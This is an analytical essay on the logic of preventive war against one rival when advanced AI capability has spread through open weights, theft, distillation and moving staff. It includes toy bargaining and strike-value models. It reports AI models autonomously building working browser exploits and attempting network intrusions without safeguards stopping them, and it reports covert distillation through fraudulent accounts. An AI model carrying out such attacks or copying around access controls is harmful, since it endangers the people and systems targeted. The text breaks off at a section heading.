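# Preventive war against one rival when advanced AI capability has spread to many actors

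## Why would a state attack a rising rival, and what changes when the capability can be copied?

In a preventive war, one state attacks another to stop it from growing stronger, even though the other is not about to attack. The attacker expects its position to get worse and prefers to fight while it still has the advantage. Political scientists have mostly studied such wars as a contest between two states, one rising and one in relative decline, and in their models they mostly assume that a successful attack ends the rise.

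In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe how a government might consider war if it came to believe that a rival with far more capable AI could design new weapons, launch devastating cyber-attacks or even upset nuclear deterrence. They add that nobody knows whether AI can give a state so large an advantage. A trained AI system is also a file that people can copy. By the time a government is ready to attack one rival, other states, companies and members of the public may have the same capability or something near it, and they would still have it after the attack.

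### Prevention and pre-emption

*Preventive War* (Levy 2011) defines prevention as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse power shift between two states, and summarizes the reasoning as "better now than later". A power shift is a change in how well two states would fare if they fought, and so in what each can demand without fighting. A state that expects an adverse shift may fear losing a later war, or having to keep giving way in peacetime as its rival asks for more.

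A state pre-empts when it strikes because an attack on it seems imminent. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study for the US Air Force, distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive attacks by motive. A state that pre-empts wants to strike first rather than second, while a state that attacks preventively wants to fight sooner rather than later. The standard example of pre-emption is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and then Syria because it expected a coordinated assault. *Striking First* describes it as arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. Preventive attacks are more common and include Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, although the US and British governments described that war as pre-emption.

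To pre-empt an attack, leaders must judge whether a rival's existing forces are about to move, but to act preventively they must forecast what the rival will be able to do years later. Such forecasts can be wrong. German leaders in 1914, for example, overestimated how fast Russia's economy was growing. AI is probably even harder to forecast. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles, and that current measurements of it are imprecise and often wrong.

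The categories are not always distinct. The threat from Osirak was years away, yet Israel believed it could stop the threat only by striking at once. Scholars also disagree about particular wars. RAND's researchers leave out Pearl Harbor, arguing that Japan wanted to cripple American sea power before conquering Southeast Asia, whereas Levy treats the attack as a decision driven by fear of decline. Levy can think of no war that the preventive motive was sufficient to cause by itself, so it is safer to treat that motive as a pressure towards war than as a full explanation of one.

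The distinction also matters legally, because international law accepts genuine pre-emption as self-defence but usually does not accept prevention. *A more secure world* (2004), a report by a senior United Nations panel, leaves preventive force to the Security Council and proposes five tests that the Council should apply before it authorises any military action. One is whether the action has a reasonable chance of meeting the threat, with consequences no worse than those of doing nothing. A state that wanted approval to strike one of many holders of the same capability would first have to explain what would count as meeting the threat.

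### Why the two states do not make a deal

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree on something close to the division of land or influence that fighting would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, took the central puzzle about war to be why states still fight. A rising state has a strong incentive to make concessions to a rival that is stronger for the moment, and Fearon complained that earlier writers on preventive war had typically not asked why it fails to offer enough.

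Fearon explains such attacks by the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its later strength. Even if it sincerely promises today to accept a modest share, it can demand more next year with a better army, and the weakened state will agree because it would probably lose a war. No court or police force can enforce the earlier bargain. The declining state foresees this and may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

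In Fearon's model, states can fight a preventive war even though each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, and neither has to be unusually greedy. Before 1914, for example, Russian leaders might have liked to promise never to press so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary, since such a promise would have removed a reason for Austria and Germany to attack. But a stronger Russia would have pressed harder anyway, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon argues that this prospect made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the First World War.

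The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight over any new demand, its rival would gain nothing by growing stronger, and it would have no reason to attack early. But both sides know that when a demand comes, conceding will harm the declining state less than fighting would.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war and stated the general condition for it. To avoid war, the temporarily weak state must promise its opponent at least as much as the opponent could secure by fighting, but it can credibly promise only what it will not later want to take back. Concessions can keep pace with a slow shift in power, but no credible promise is large enough if power shifts in one step by more than the two sides save by staying at peace. In a model where states are very patient and war destroys a fraction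 d of everything in dispute, war follows when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of what is in dispute, a fall of a little over 0.11 is enough.

Patell and Guest think this difficulty is acute with AI, and call it the power shift problem. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it once it had powerful AI. If AI brought massive economic growth, for instance, losing a sum of money that seems large now could become trivial. They add that rivals might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on its way to one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival, and that each of these doubts lowers the pressure to attack. Writers on the subject disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is.

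Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war is cheaper than arming forever. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state. If the cost of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, he wrote, it might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, the government would have to consider whether to start the war at a time it chose.

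### A two-period example

In a simple model of this reasoning, two states divide a prize, such as territory or influence over a region, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. Each period, the rising state offers a division, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a first-period war takes the whole prize in both periods. The outcome depends on four quantities.

- p is the declining state's chance of winning if it fights now.
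- Δ is the amount by which that chance falls next period.
- δ, the discount factor, is the present worth of one unit that arrives next period. A state with δ = 0.9 values a prize of 1 next period at 0.9 today.
- k is what a war costs the declining state.

Fighting now is worth p(1 + δ) − k. With p = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and k = 0.1, that is 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23.

Peace is worth at most the following. In the first period the rising state can hand over the entire prize, worth 1, and it has nothing more to give. In the second period it will offer just enough to make fighting pointless, which is what the declining state could then expect from a war: p − Δ − k. The best possible peace is therefore worth 1 + δ(p − Δ − k). Setting this against the value of fighting, and cancelling what appears on both sides, leaves a simple condition. The declining state fights when

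δΔ > (1 − p) + (1 − δ)k.

The left side is the declining state's future loss of strength, discounted to the present. The term 1 − p is the largest concession available today, since the rising state can give up everything, while a war would win the declining state only p on average. The term (1 − δ)k is the disadvantage of bearing the cost of war now instead of one period later. The declining state bears that cost even if it doesn't fight, because a rival that knows how much the declining state wants to avoid war will offer it k less in the second period.

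With the numbers above, the right side is 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.31.

| Fall in chance of winning (Δ) | δΔ | Value of fighting now | Best possible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.23 | 1.18 | war |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.23 | 1.36 | peace |

The dividing line is a fall of about 0.34. Doubling the cost of war, k, to 0.2 raises the threshold only from 0.31 to 0.32. The present balance has a much larger effect. A declining state that would win nine times in ten has a threshold of only 0.11, because the rival can offer it little that it could not take by force.

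Fearon's own model runs for ever, and whoever wins a war decides the issue in every later period. War occurs there if δp₂ − p₁ > k(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift. With the same numbers, the fall in the declining state's chance of winning needed to cause war drops from about 0.34 to about 0.03. The fall of 0.2 that left the two states at peace in the table now brings war, since 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 is 0.15 and the right side is only 0.001. Almost all of the difference comes from victory lasting longer, since the states are no more aggressive and war is no less destructive than before.

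Levy's survey of the historical work supports this. States have a stronger reason to strike when the shift in power is larger or when leaders expect it to be permanent. In the mid-1930s, Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical factor in its choice of appeasement. Speed may also matter, because a fast shift leaves less time to find allies or arm. Even so, states often let a rival rise. Britain did not fight the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons.

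### Could the rising state give up some of its strength?

Fearon noted that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. Chadefaux (2011) proved this formally in *Bargaining over power*. He first derives, from a two-period model, a condition that is algebraically the same as the one above. He then lets the two states bargain over military resources as well as the prize, and war never happens in the model, however large or fast the shift in power would have been.

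States do make such bargains. Chadefaux cites the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, demilitarised zones, and the mutual withdrawal of troops from the border between India and Pakistan in 2002. A large power shift therefore cannot explain a war by itself. Something must also have made a bargain over power impossible or not worth making. Chadefaux examines several possible causes, including third parties and domestic politics.

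Copying belongs on that list. Inspectors can watch a state scrap its missiles and count those that remain, but they cannot easily confirm that a state has deleted every copy of an AI model. Even an entirely honest rising state cannot surrender the copies that other people have.

In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher reports another challenge to the standard account, from the political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that dangerous power shifts almost always come from a decision to arm and seldom from uneven economic growth. Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s without alarming the United States, because neither built a powerful military. A state that can detect a rival's arms programme in time can threaten to attack, which should deter the rival from starting the programme, so war requires some uncertainty about what the rival is doing. This is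 a serious amendment to Fearon's account, but the threat still works only if an attack would really set the rival back.

### What a victory has to remove

All these models share the assumption that winning a war removes both the power shift and the rival's ability to benefit from it. In Fearon's model, the winner sets the outcome for good, and in Powell's, war is a lottery that eliminates one of the two sides.

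This is a fair simplification for an army or a factory. If a state destroys a rival's fleet under construction, the rival won't have that fleet next year. Levy adds that a strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Even then, the same target has to do the rebuilding at its own expense, and the attacker knows where to look.

The assumption fits badly when others have already copied the capability. In the table, the declining state chose war when Δ was 0.4. But if another state has copied whatever lay behind the rival's rise, and will press the same demands in the second period after the rival's defeat, victory brings the whole prize only once. Afterwards the declining state gets only the 0.2 that a weakened state can get (0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1). Fighting is then worth 0.7 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.2) − 0.1, or about 0.73, while the best deal with the rival is still worth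 1.18. War was slightly better than peace before the capability was copied and is now much worse, although the attacker's chance of winning has not changed.

This is the extreme case. A real war might remove part of the shift, because the other state might be friendlier than the rival or less able to use what it had copied. But copying still weakens the case for war, and it weakens Eisenhower's argument in the same way. A state that fights to stop paying for deterrence saves money only if it has no one else left to deter.

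Copying also reduces the fear that would lead to war. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. If the declining state can soon obtain the capability itself, its rival's advantage is temporary and a weaker reason to attack. Whether the capability's spread makes a strike less tempting overall or only less useful depends on who gets the copies and what they can do with them.

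### How AI capability spreads

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on data. Whoever copies the weights has the model. Methods are the knowledge of how to train or run a model, such as which data to use, how to arrange the training and how to get more work out of the same machines. Methods can spread without the weights. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that training and running a model require. It is physical, so a state can buy, seize or destroy it, but nobody can copy it. A holder is any state, firm or group that has the weights or the methods in question.

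Theft is the most direct way to copy the capability. An intruder or disloyal employee who copies a model's weights from a developer's computers has an exact duplicate, and the developer may not notice because it still has the original.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone may download a copy of its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes such release for the most capable systems, describes the control the developer gives up. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can watch how people use it, limit or cut off their access, and withdraw the model altogether. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the copy for another purpose, remove its safety features, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and pass it on, all without the developer knowing. The paper also lists benefits of open models,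 including independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies.

Once a developer has published a model, no later decision can undo it. Websites that host models can take one down, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that is a significant barrier to casual users with bad intentions. Determined ones can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. Bombing the original developer's data centre would achieve less than a takedown, because it would not remove the public download page. The same report estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open models on prominent tests.

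Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. A newcomer can do this by sending the stronger model a great many questions and collecting the answers. It may need only ordinary customer access, and it never sees the weights. The result is an imitation of the stronger model, not an exact copy. The owner can try to detect and block distillation, but it cannot take back answers it has already sent.

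Methods spread when staff move. An engineer who changes employers or goes home to another country may be able to rebuild much of what the old team knew, given enough compute. The last route is independent discovery, which requires no contact with the rival. Researchers who read the same papers and work on similar machines may arrive at the same technique, so a state that struck one laboratory just before a breakthrough might only let another get there first.

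These routes differ in whether a strike could close them. Distillation requires the stronger model to be running somewhere, so destroying every machine that runs it would close that route. Destroying the rival would not stop other actors from using files already stolen or published, drawing on engineers who already work elsewhere, or making the same discoveries independently.

### Counting holders and strikers

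The standard models have one threat and one state that might attack it. When a capability has spread, there can be several of each. Let N be the number of holders that could threaten the striker, and let M be the number of states that would gain if anyone struck the rising rival. M includes states that would never carry out the attack themselves.

Four more quantities describe the strike. The chance that a holder left alone becomes a threat is q, and the striker's loss if one does is L. The chance that a strike stops a holder that would otherwise have become a threat is e. The striker's total loss from carrying out the strike, including retaliation, diplomatic damage and military spending, is c.

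A single holder, left alone, imposes an expected loss of q × L. A strike removes a fraction e of that loss, so it is worthwhile when q × e × L is greater than its cost, c. When N is larger than one, e is the easiest of these quantities to misread, because it measures success against the target alone. A strike can work perfectly, with e equal to 1, and leave the other N − 1 holders unchanged.

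## Who holds advanced AI capability now, and what do most holders lack?

The number of holders, N, depends on how capable a model must be for its holder to count as a threat. In December 2026 only a few companies had the strongest models, and as far as outsiders could tell, all of them were American. But anyone with enough disk space could download a model about as good as the best one on sale three months earlier. Most who download it lack the computing power to train a successor or run it on a large scale.

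### Counting the holders

Developers test their strongest models privately before selling access to them, so outsiders know about these models mainly from what the companies disclose. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), the American developers of the Claude and GPT models, announced that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. At least two companies therefore have models this capable. Google is probably a third, since Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased in May 2026. A Chinese developer might also have a better model than it has published, and public tests would not reveal it.

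Three American companies hold the strongest public models. Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. In an October issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166. Customers can use these models but are not holders, because they can't download them and the companies can cut off their access.

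The open-weight models rank below these. China's Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, says it has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. China's Z.ai offers GLM-5.3. France's Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. In *Sharper* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems.

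We can list the developers of advanced AI models but not the holders, because nobody keeps a register of downloads or of copies made from them. A government that thought Kimi K3.1 Pro dangerous enough to go to war over would have no way to find out how many actors held it.

### How far behind are the open models?

Raschka (2026) made the most recent measurement in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

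When Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the lag was only 64 days. It grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Earlier releases show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The lag behind the strongest unreleased models would therefore be longer by however long their developers held them back.

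Government testers have mostly found a longer lag. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It later judged GLM-5.2, from June, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI measured the lag on its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did the same using only cybersecurity tests.

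| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag behind public closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best available since January, on average | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 (cybersecurity) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI, after June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |

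Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. Anyone considering a preventive strike should treat three months as the low end of the estimates.

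A government also can't judge from a lag in months whether a model is good enough for a particular attack. Bogaart and colleagues describe an October experiment with GLM-5.3, a model some six months behind the leaders. Epoch's researchers gave it published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from each fix to the flaw, then built webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, without human help, for about $1,000 each. The model ran in an offline test environment, and the researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome.

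The leaders remain well ahead in cyber capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, compared Kimi K3 with the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software behind Chrome, the best models took full control in an average of 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

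### How the capability has spread

Distillation is the best-documented route. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distillation on an industrial scale. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used pools of accounts and bought access through resellers who hid where the questions came from. MiniMax allegedly redirected its questions to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

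Some of this copying captures methods as well as answers. The agencies say DeepSeek prompted American models to write out their reasoning step by step, which teaches the new model how to approach a problem.

Anthropic had published its own figures in February. According to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many to pass as ordinary customers.

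The accusers have an interest in the matter, since the companies are losing business to cheaper rivals and the US government is trying to slow China's AI industry. China's embassy dismissed an earlier White House accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. But three American developers published evidence separately, and Toner (2026), a researcher on US-China competition and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that there is strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. The evidence that the Chinese state directs the distillation is weaker. SecureWorld points out that the agencies infer that the government is aware of it but document no orders.

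It is also unclear how much capability the Chinese companies gained, which Just Security notes is hard to measure from outside. The agencies say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Judging by Raschka's dates, Fable 5 became public around 9 June, and Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July, so it had about five weeks unless it had earlier access. Most of K3's ability probably came from Moonshot's own research and from older models, some of which the agencies also list. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in cyber-attacks fits the distillation allegations. If so, a distilled model can match the original on common tasks but lack the abilities that would most worry a rival government.

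The evidence of theft is thinner. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), written for an American advocacy group, lists direct theft of American AI technology as a separate part of a Chinese campaign. Stealing the weights of an unreleased model would put the thief level with the leaders at once. Outsiders are also least likely to hear about this route, because the thief has good reason to keep quiet and a victim that discovers the loss may prefer to do the same. The number of actors with the most advanced capability could therefore be higher than any public count.

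Open releases are easy to identify. Within six weeks in late 2026, companies in France, China and the United States each openly released a large new model, so the supply no longer depends on any one government's policy. A shortage of computing power can encourage open release. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights let other organisations run K3 on their own computers, so the model could spread much further than Moonshot could have spread it alone.

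Anthropic and OpenAI say they separately found cryptographic weaknesses "in recent months". They reported the weaknesses to the US government and have withheld their methods and the exact dates. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, so any sufficiently capable model might have found them. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they are moving their systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027 instead of relying on secrecy.

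This is good evidence that a lead in one capability can be very short, but it is only one case. The companies have not disclosed how many weeks apart they were or whether they found the same weaknesses. They work in the same country, hire from the same pool of researchers and have similar access to chips. A developer with a tenth of their computing power might have taken much longer.

### What a copy leaves out

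Holders differ most in compute. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China, and the remaining 18% to all other countries. These figures are based on where the chips are located, but developers can also use chips in other countries. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a large and growing Chinese deficit in computing power, which developers try to reduce by smuggling chips and renting machines abroad.

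Companies are just as unequal. Google designs its own AI chips, and in one quarter of 2026 its supplier Broadcom doubled the total computing power of the chips it shipped. That summer, Moonshot was turning customers away.

The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew faster, at roughly sixfold. At a steady 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all the computing power ever delivered would have arrived in the past twelve months. A developer that received no new chips for a year would therefore lose more than half its share of the world's total, even if it kept all the chips it had.

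How much this matters depends on whether a holder wants to train a model or run one. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used about 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Qwen3-235B, a July 2025 model that uses 22 billion of its parameters at a time. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per active parameter to produce one token, or 44 billion here. Training the model therefore took as much computation as producing about 109 trillion tokens, which would take a holder 300 years at a billion tokens a day. A holder who downloads the weights does not have to repeat the training computation.

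A copy of a very large model still needs a lot of hardware. If each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion parameters takes one byte, the weights fill 3 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that the US government now allows the company to sell to China, has 141 gigabytes, so one working copy needs at least 22 of them. A medium-sized company could buy or rent that many. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues roughly estimated in *AI and International Security* (February 2026) that the United States had more than five million AI chips. Five million H200s could hold over 200,000 copies of the model, and each copy can work on many tasks at once.

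Extra computing power also improves a model's answers. Pruet and colleagues explain that current models can solve many problems only by reasoning for a long time, which takes more computation. Two holders of identical weights can therefore have quite different capabilities if one has more computing power. Pruet and colleagues list as unresolved whether the computing power available for running models will decide a country's economic growth and military advantage.

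A developer five or six months behind the leader seems to need only a fraction of the leader's computing power to keep up, but it would need far more to get ahead. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. By Epoch's estimates, training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about eleven times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ used for Kimi K2.5. The comparison is rough because Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and the Kimi figure excludes the computation used to generate any model outputs it learned from.

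Falling prices help holders in a similar way. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. If the average rate applied to the Firefox attacks, an exploit that cost $1,000 in October would cost about $77 a year later. These are the costs of using a model, not of training one. Once a capability has spread, its holders can use it more cheaply each year, but cheaper use does not give them the means to build the next leading model.

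### Are the leaders pulling away?

The leaders now use their own models to speed up their research, and followers may not be able to keep pace. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the increase probably comes from AI's help with the research. Readers can't check the central estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate too.

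Raschka's scores are consistent with faster progress. The top score among public closed models rose from about 323 to 337 in the twelve weeks to the start of September, then to 368 in the next ten. If progress has sped up, a constant lag in days means a growing gap in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, but five days later Anthropic released a model that scored 31 points higher. Bogaart and colleagues also find that Claude Fable 5.2 is above the trend of earlier models on Epoch's index, though they caution that it is a single data point.

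Other measurements show followers keeping up or gaining. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute had put the lag of open-weight models in cyber-attacks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch's estimates of the general lag rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Each stronger public model also gives followers a better source for distillation. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best models private, but it would give up the income from selling them.

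The number of actors with the newest capabilities will most likely stay very small, while the number with capabilities a few months older keeps growing. A rival government might reasonably fear either group, since the leaders could gain a large advantage over it and any of the many holders of older models could attack it.

Skilled people can move between holders, but unlike weights, they can work in only one place at a time. Running a downloaded model takes much less skill than training one, and the Firefox experiment suggests that models are reducing the expertise an attacker needs. The table lists what each kind of holder has, and its entry for a thief is hypothetical.

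| Holder | Weights | Methods | Compute | Skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) | Strongest models, public and unreleased | Newest, mostly secret | Enough to train leading models and serve very many users | Many |
| Chinese developers (Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba) | Their own, roughly 2 to 8 months behind | Strong, partly learned from American models | Short, with some rented abroad or smuggled | Many |
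| Other open-weight developers (Amazon, Mistral) | Their own; Ergo is about 6 months behind | Enough to train large models | Varies widely by company | Many |
| Companies that host other developers' open models | Copies of open models | Enough to run and adapt them | Enough to serve many users | Mainly engineers who run models |
| States without a leading developer | Copies of open models | Published research | Small shares of the 18% outside the United States and China | Few |
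| Small groups and individuals | Copies of open models | Public tools and instructions | A few chips, owned or rented | Very few |
| A thief of unreleased weights | Exact copy of a leading model | Possibly none beyond the copy | Whatever it already had | Whatever it already had |

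## How does each additional holder change what a strike is worth?

A strike on a lone holder is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent, q × e × L, is greater than its cost, c. With several holders, the value of a strike also depends on how their threats combine. If any one of them can cause the whole loss, each additional holder reduces the value of striking one of them. A strike that is clearly worthwhile against a lone holder can stop being worthwhile with as few as three holders.

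The small model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it comes from no published study.

### One loss that any holder can cause

Suppose each of N holders independently has a chance q of becoming a threat. The striker loses L if at least one holder becomes a threat, and loses nothing more if others do too. This fits a loss such as national independence, which a state can't lose again once it is gone.

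Without a strike, the striker escapes the loss only if all N holders fail, which has a chance of (1 − q)^N. A strike on one holder cuts that holder's chance of success from q to q(1 − e) and does nothing to the others. The chance that everyone fails rises to (1 − q + eq)(1 − q)^(N − 1). The difference between the two chances is eq(1 − q)^(N − 1), so the striker gains

e·q·L·(1 − q)^(N − 1).

The first part, eqL, is the gain from striking a lone rival. The second part is the chance that none of the other holders, which are not struck, causes the loss. If any of them does, the loss happens anyway and the strike makes no difference.

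The table uses q = 0.5, L = 100, e = 0.8 and c = 15.

| Holders (N) | Expected loss without a strike | Expected loss after striking one holder | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 | +25 |
| 2 | 75 | 55 | 20 | +5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 10 | −5 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 88.75 | 5 | −10 |

In the table, each additional holder increases the danger to a government but reduces what it would gain by striking any one of them, so it has less reason to attack when it faces three holders than when it faces one.

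If L were ten times as large, the gain from striking a lone rival would be 400, but it would still halve with each new holder. The tenfold increase would therefore raise the maximum number of holders at which striking one is worthwhile only from two to five.

The chance q matters more. With q = 0.05 and L = 1,000, the gain against a lone rival is again 40, but each extra holder lowers the gain by only 5%, so the strike is worthwhile with as many as 20 holders. A government therefore needs to estimate the chance that all the other holders will fail, because it learns little from counting them. One strong holder can matter more than many weak ones. In the original example, a second holder with a 50% chance of success cuts the gain from 40 to 20, while six extra holders with a 5% chance each would together cut it only to 29.

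Each strike also makes the next one worth more, because it leaves fewer holders who could cause the loss. Against three holders, the first strike gains 10, the second 18 and the third about 32. Striking all three gains 60 for a cost of 45, although striking only one or two gains less than it costs. With four holders, even striking all of them gains only about 59 for a cost of 60.

A government could therefore reject a single strike as pointless and still favour a larger war. But this calculation assumes that the government can find and strike every holder, and that each strike would bring it the same losses. A holder might be an ally, a company in the government's own country or an unidentified person who downloaded a file.

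### Other ways for threats to combine

Each holder may instead do separate damage. If ten criminal groups can each rob a country's banks, the tenth robbery does about as much damage as the first. The gain from stopping one group is then eqL, or 40, however many others there are. The strike is worth making, but with ten holders it reduces the expected loss only from 500 to 460.

Many losses fall between these extremes. If the first success causes a loss of L and each further success adds a fraction s of L, the gain from a strike is eqL × [s + (1 − s)(1 − q)^(N − 1)]. With the numbers above, the strike is worthwhile against any number of holders if s is above 0.375.

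If all the holders succeed or fail together, striking one gains nothing once there are two or more, because either the others succeed anyway or there was no success to prevent. Copies of the same weights come close to this case, since they all have the same abilities. Even a moderate chance that the holders will succeed or fail together greatly weakens the case for striking. With two holders, the strike is no longer worthwhile once that chance reaches one in four.

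A strike gains value if the other holders depend on the target for new models, as a company does when it trains its models by distilling another company's. Suppose a successful strike also lowers every other holder's chance from q to r. The gain becomes e·L·[(1 − r)^(N − 1) − (1 − q)^N]. If r is 0.2, striking one of three holders gains about 41, slightly more than striking a lone rival. A fall from 0.5 to 0.44 would be enough for the strike to break even. This applies only if the target is the supplier, because striking a follower that learns from the leaders cuts nobody off. Even a strike on the supplier leaves existing copies in use.

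Holders may also check one another. A state with powerful AI can do less harm if several others can resist it, so the loss, L, shrinks as the number of holders, N, grows. As a rough example, let L be 100 divided by N, and let a successful strike remove the target. With two holders, the expected loss is 37.5. Removing one raises it to 50, because the survivor no longer has a competitor to hold it back. The striker ends up worse off even if the strike has no other downside. Any strength the surviving power gains from its rival's defeat would add to the loss.

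The table compares the gains under each assumption, before subtracting the cost of 15.

| Assumption | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any holder can cause one shared loss | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Each holder does separate damage | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All succeed or fail together | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Others depend on the target (r = 0.2) | 40 | 44 | 41 |
| Holders check one another | 40 | −10 | −7 |

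### How much time does a strike buy?

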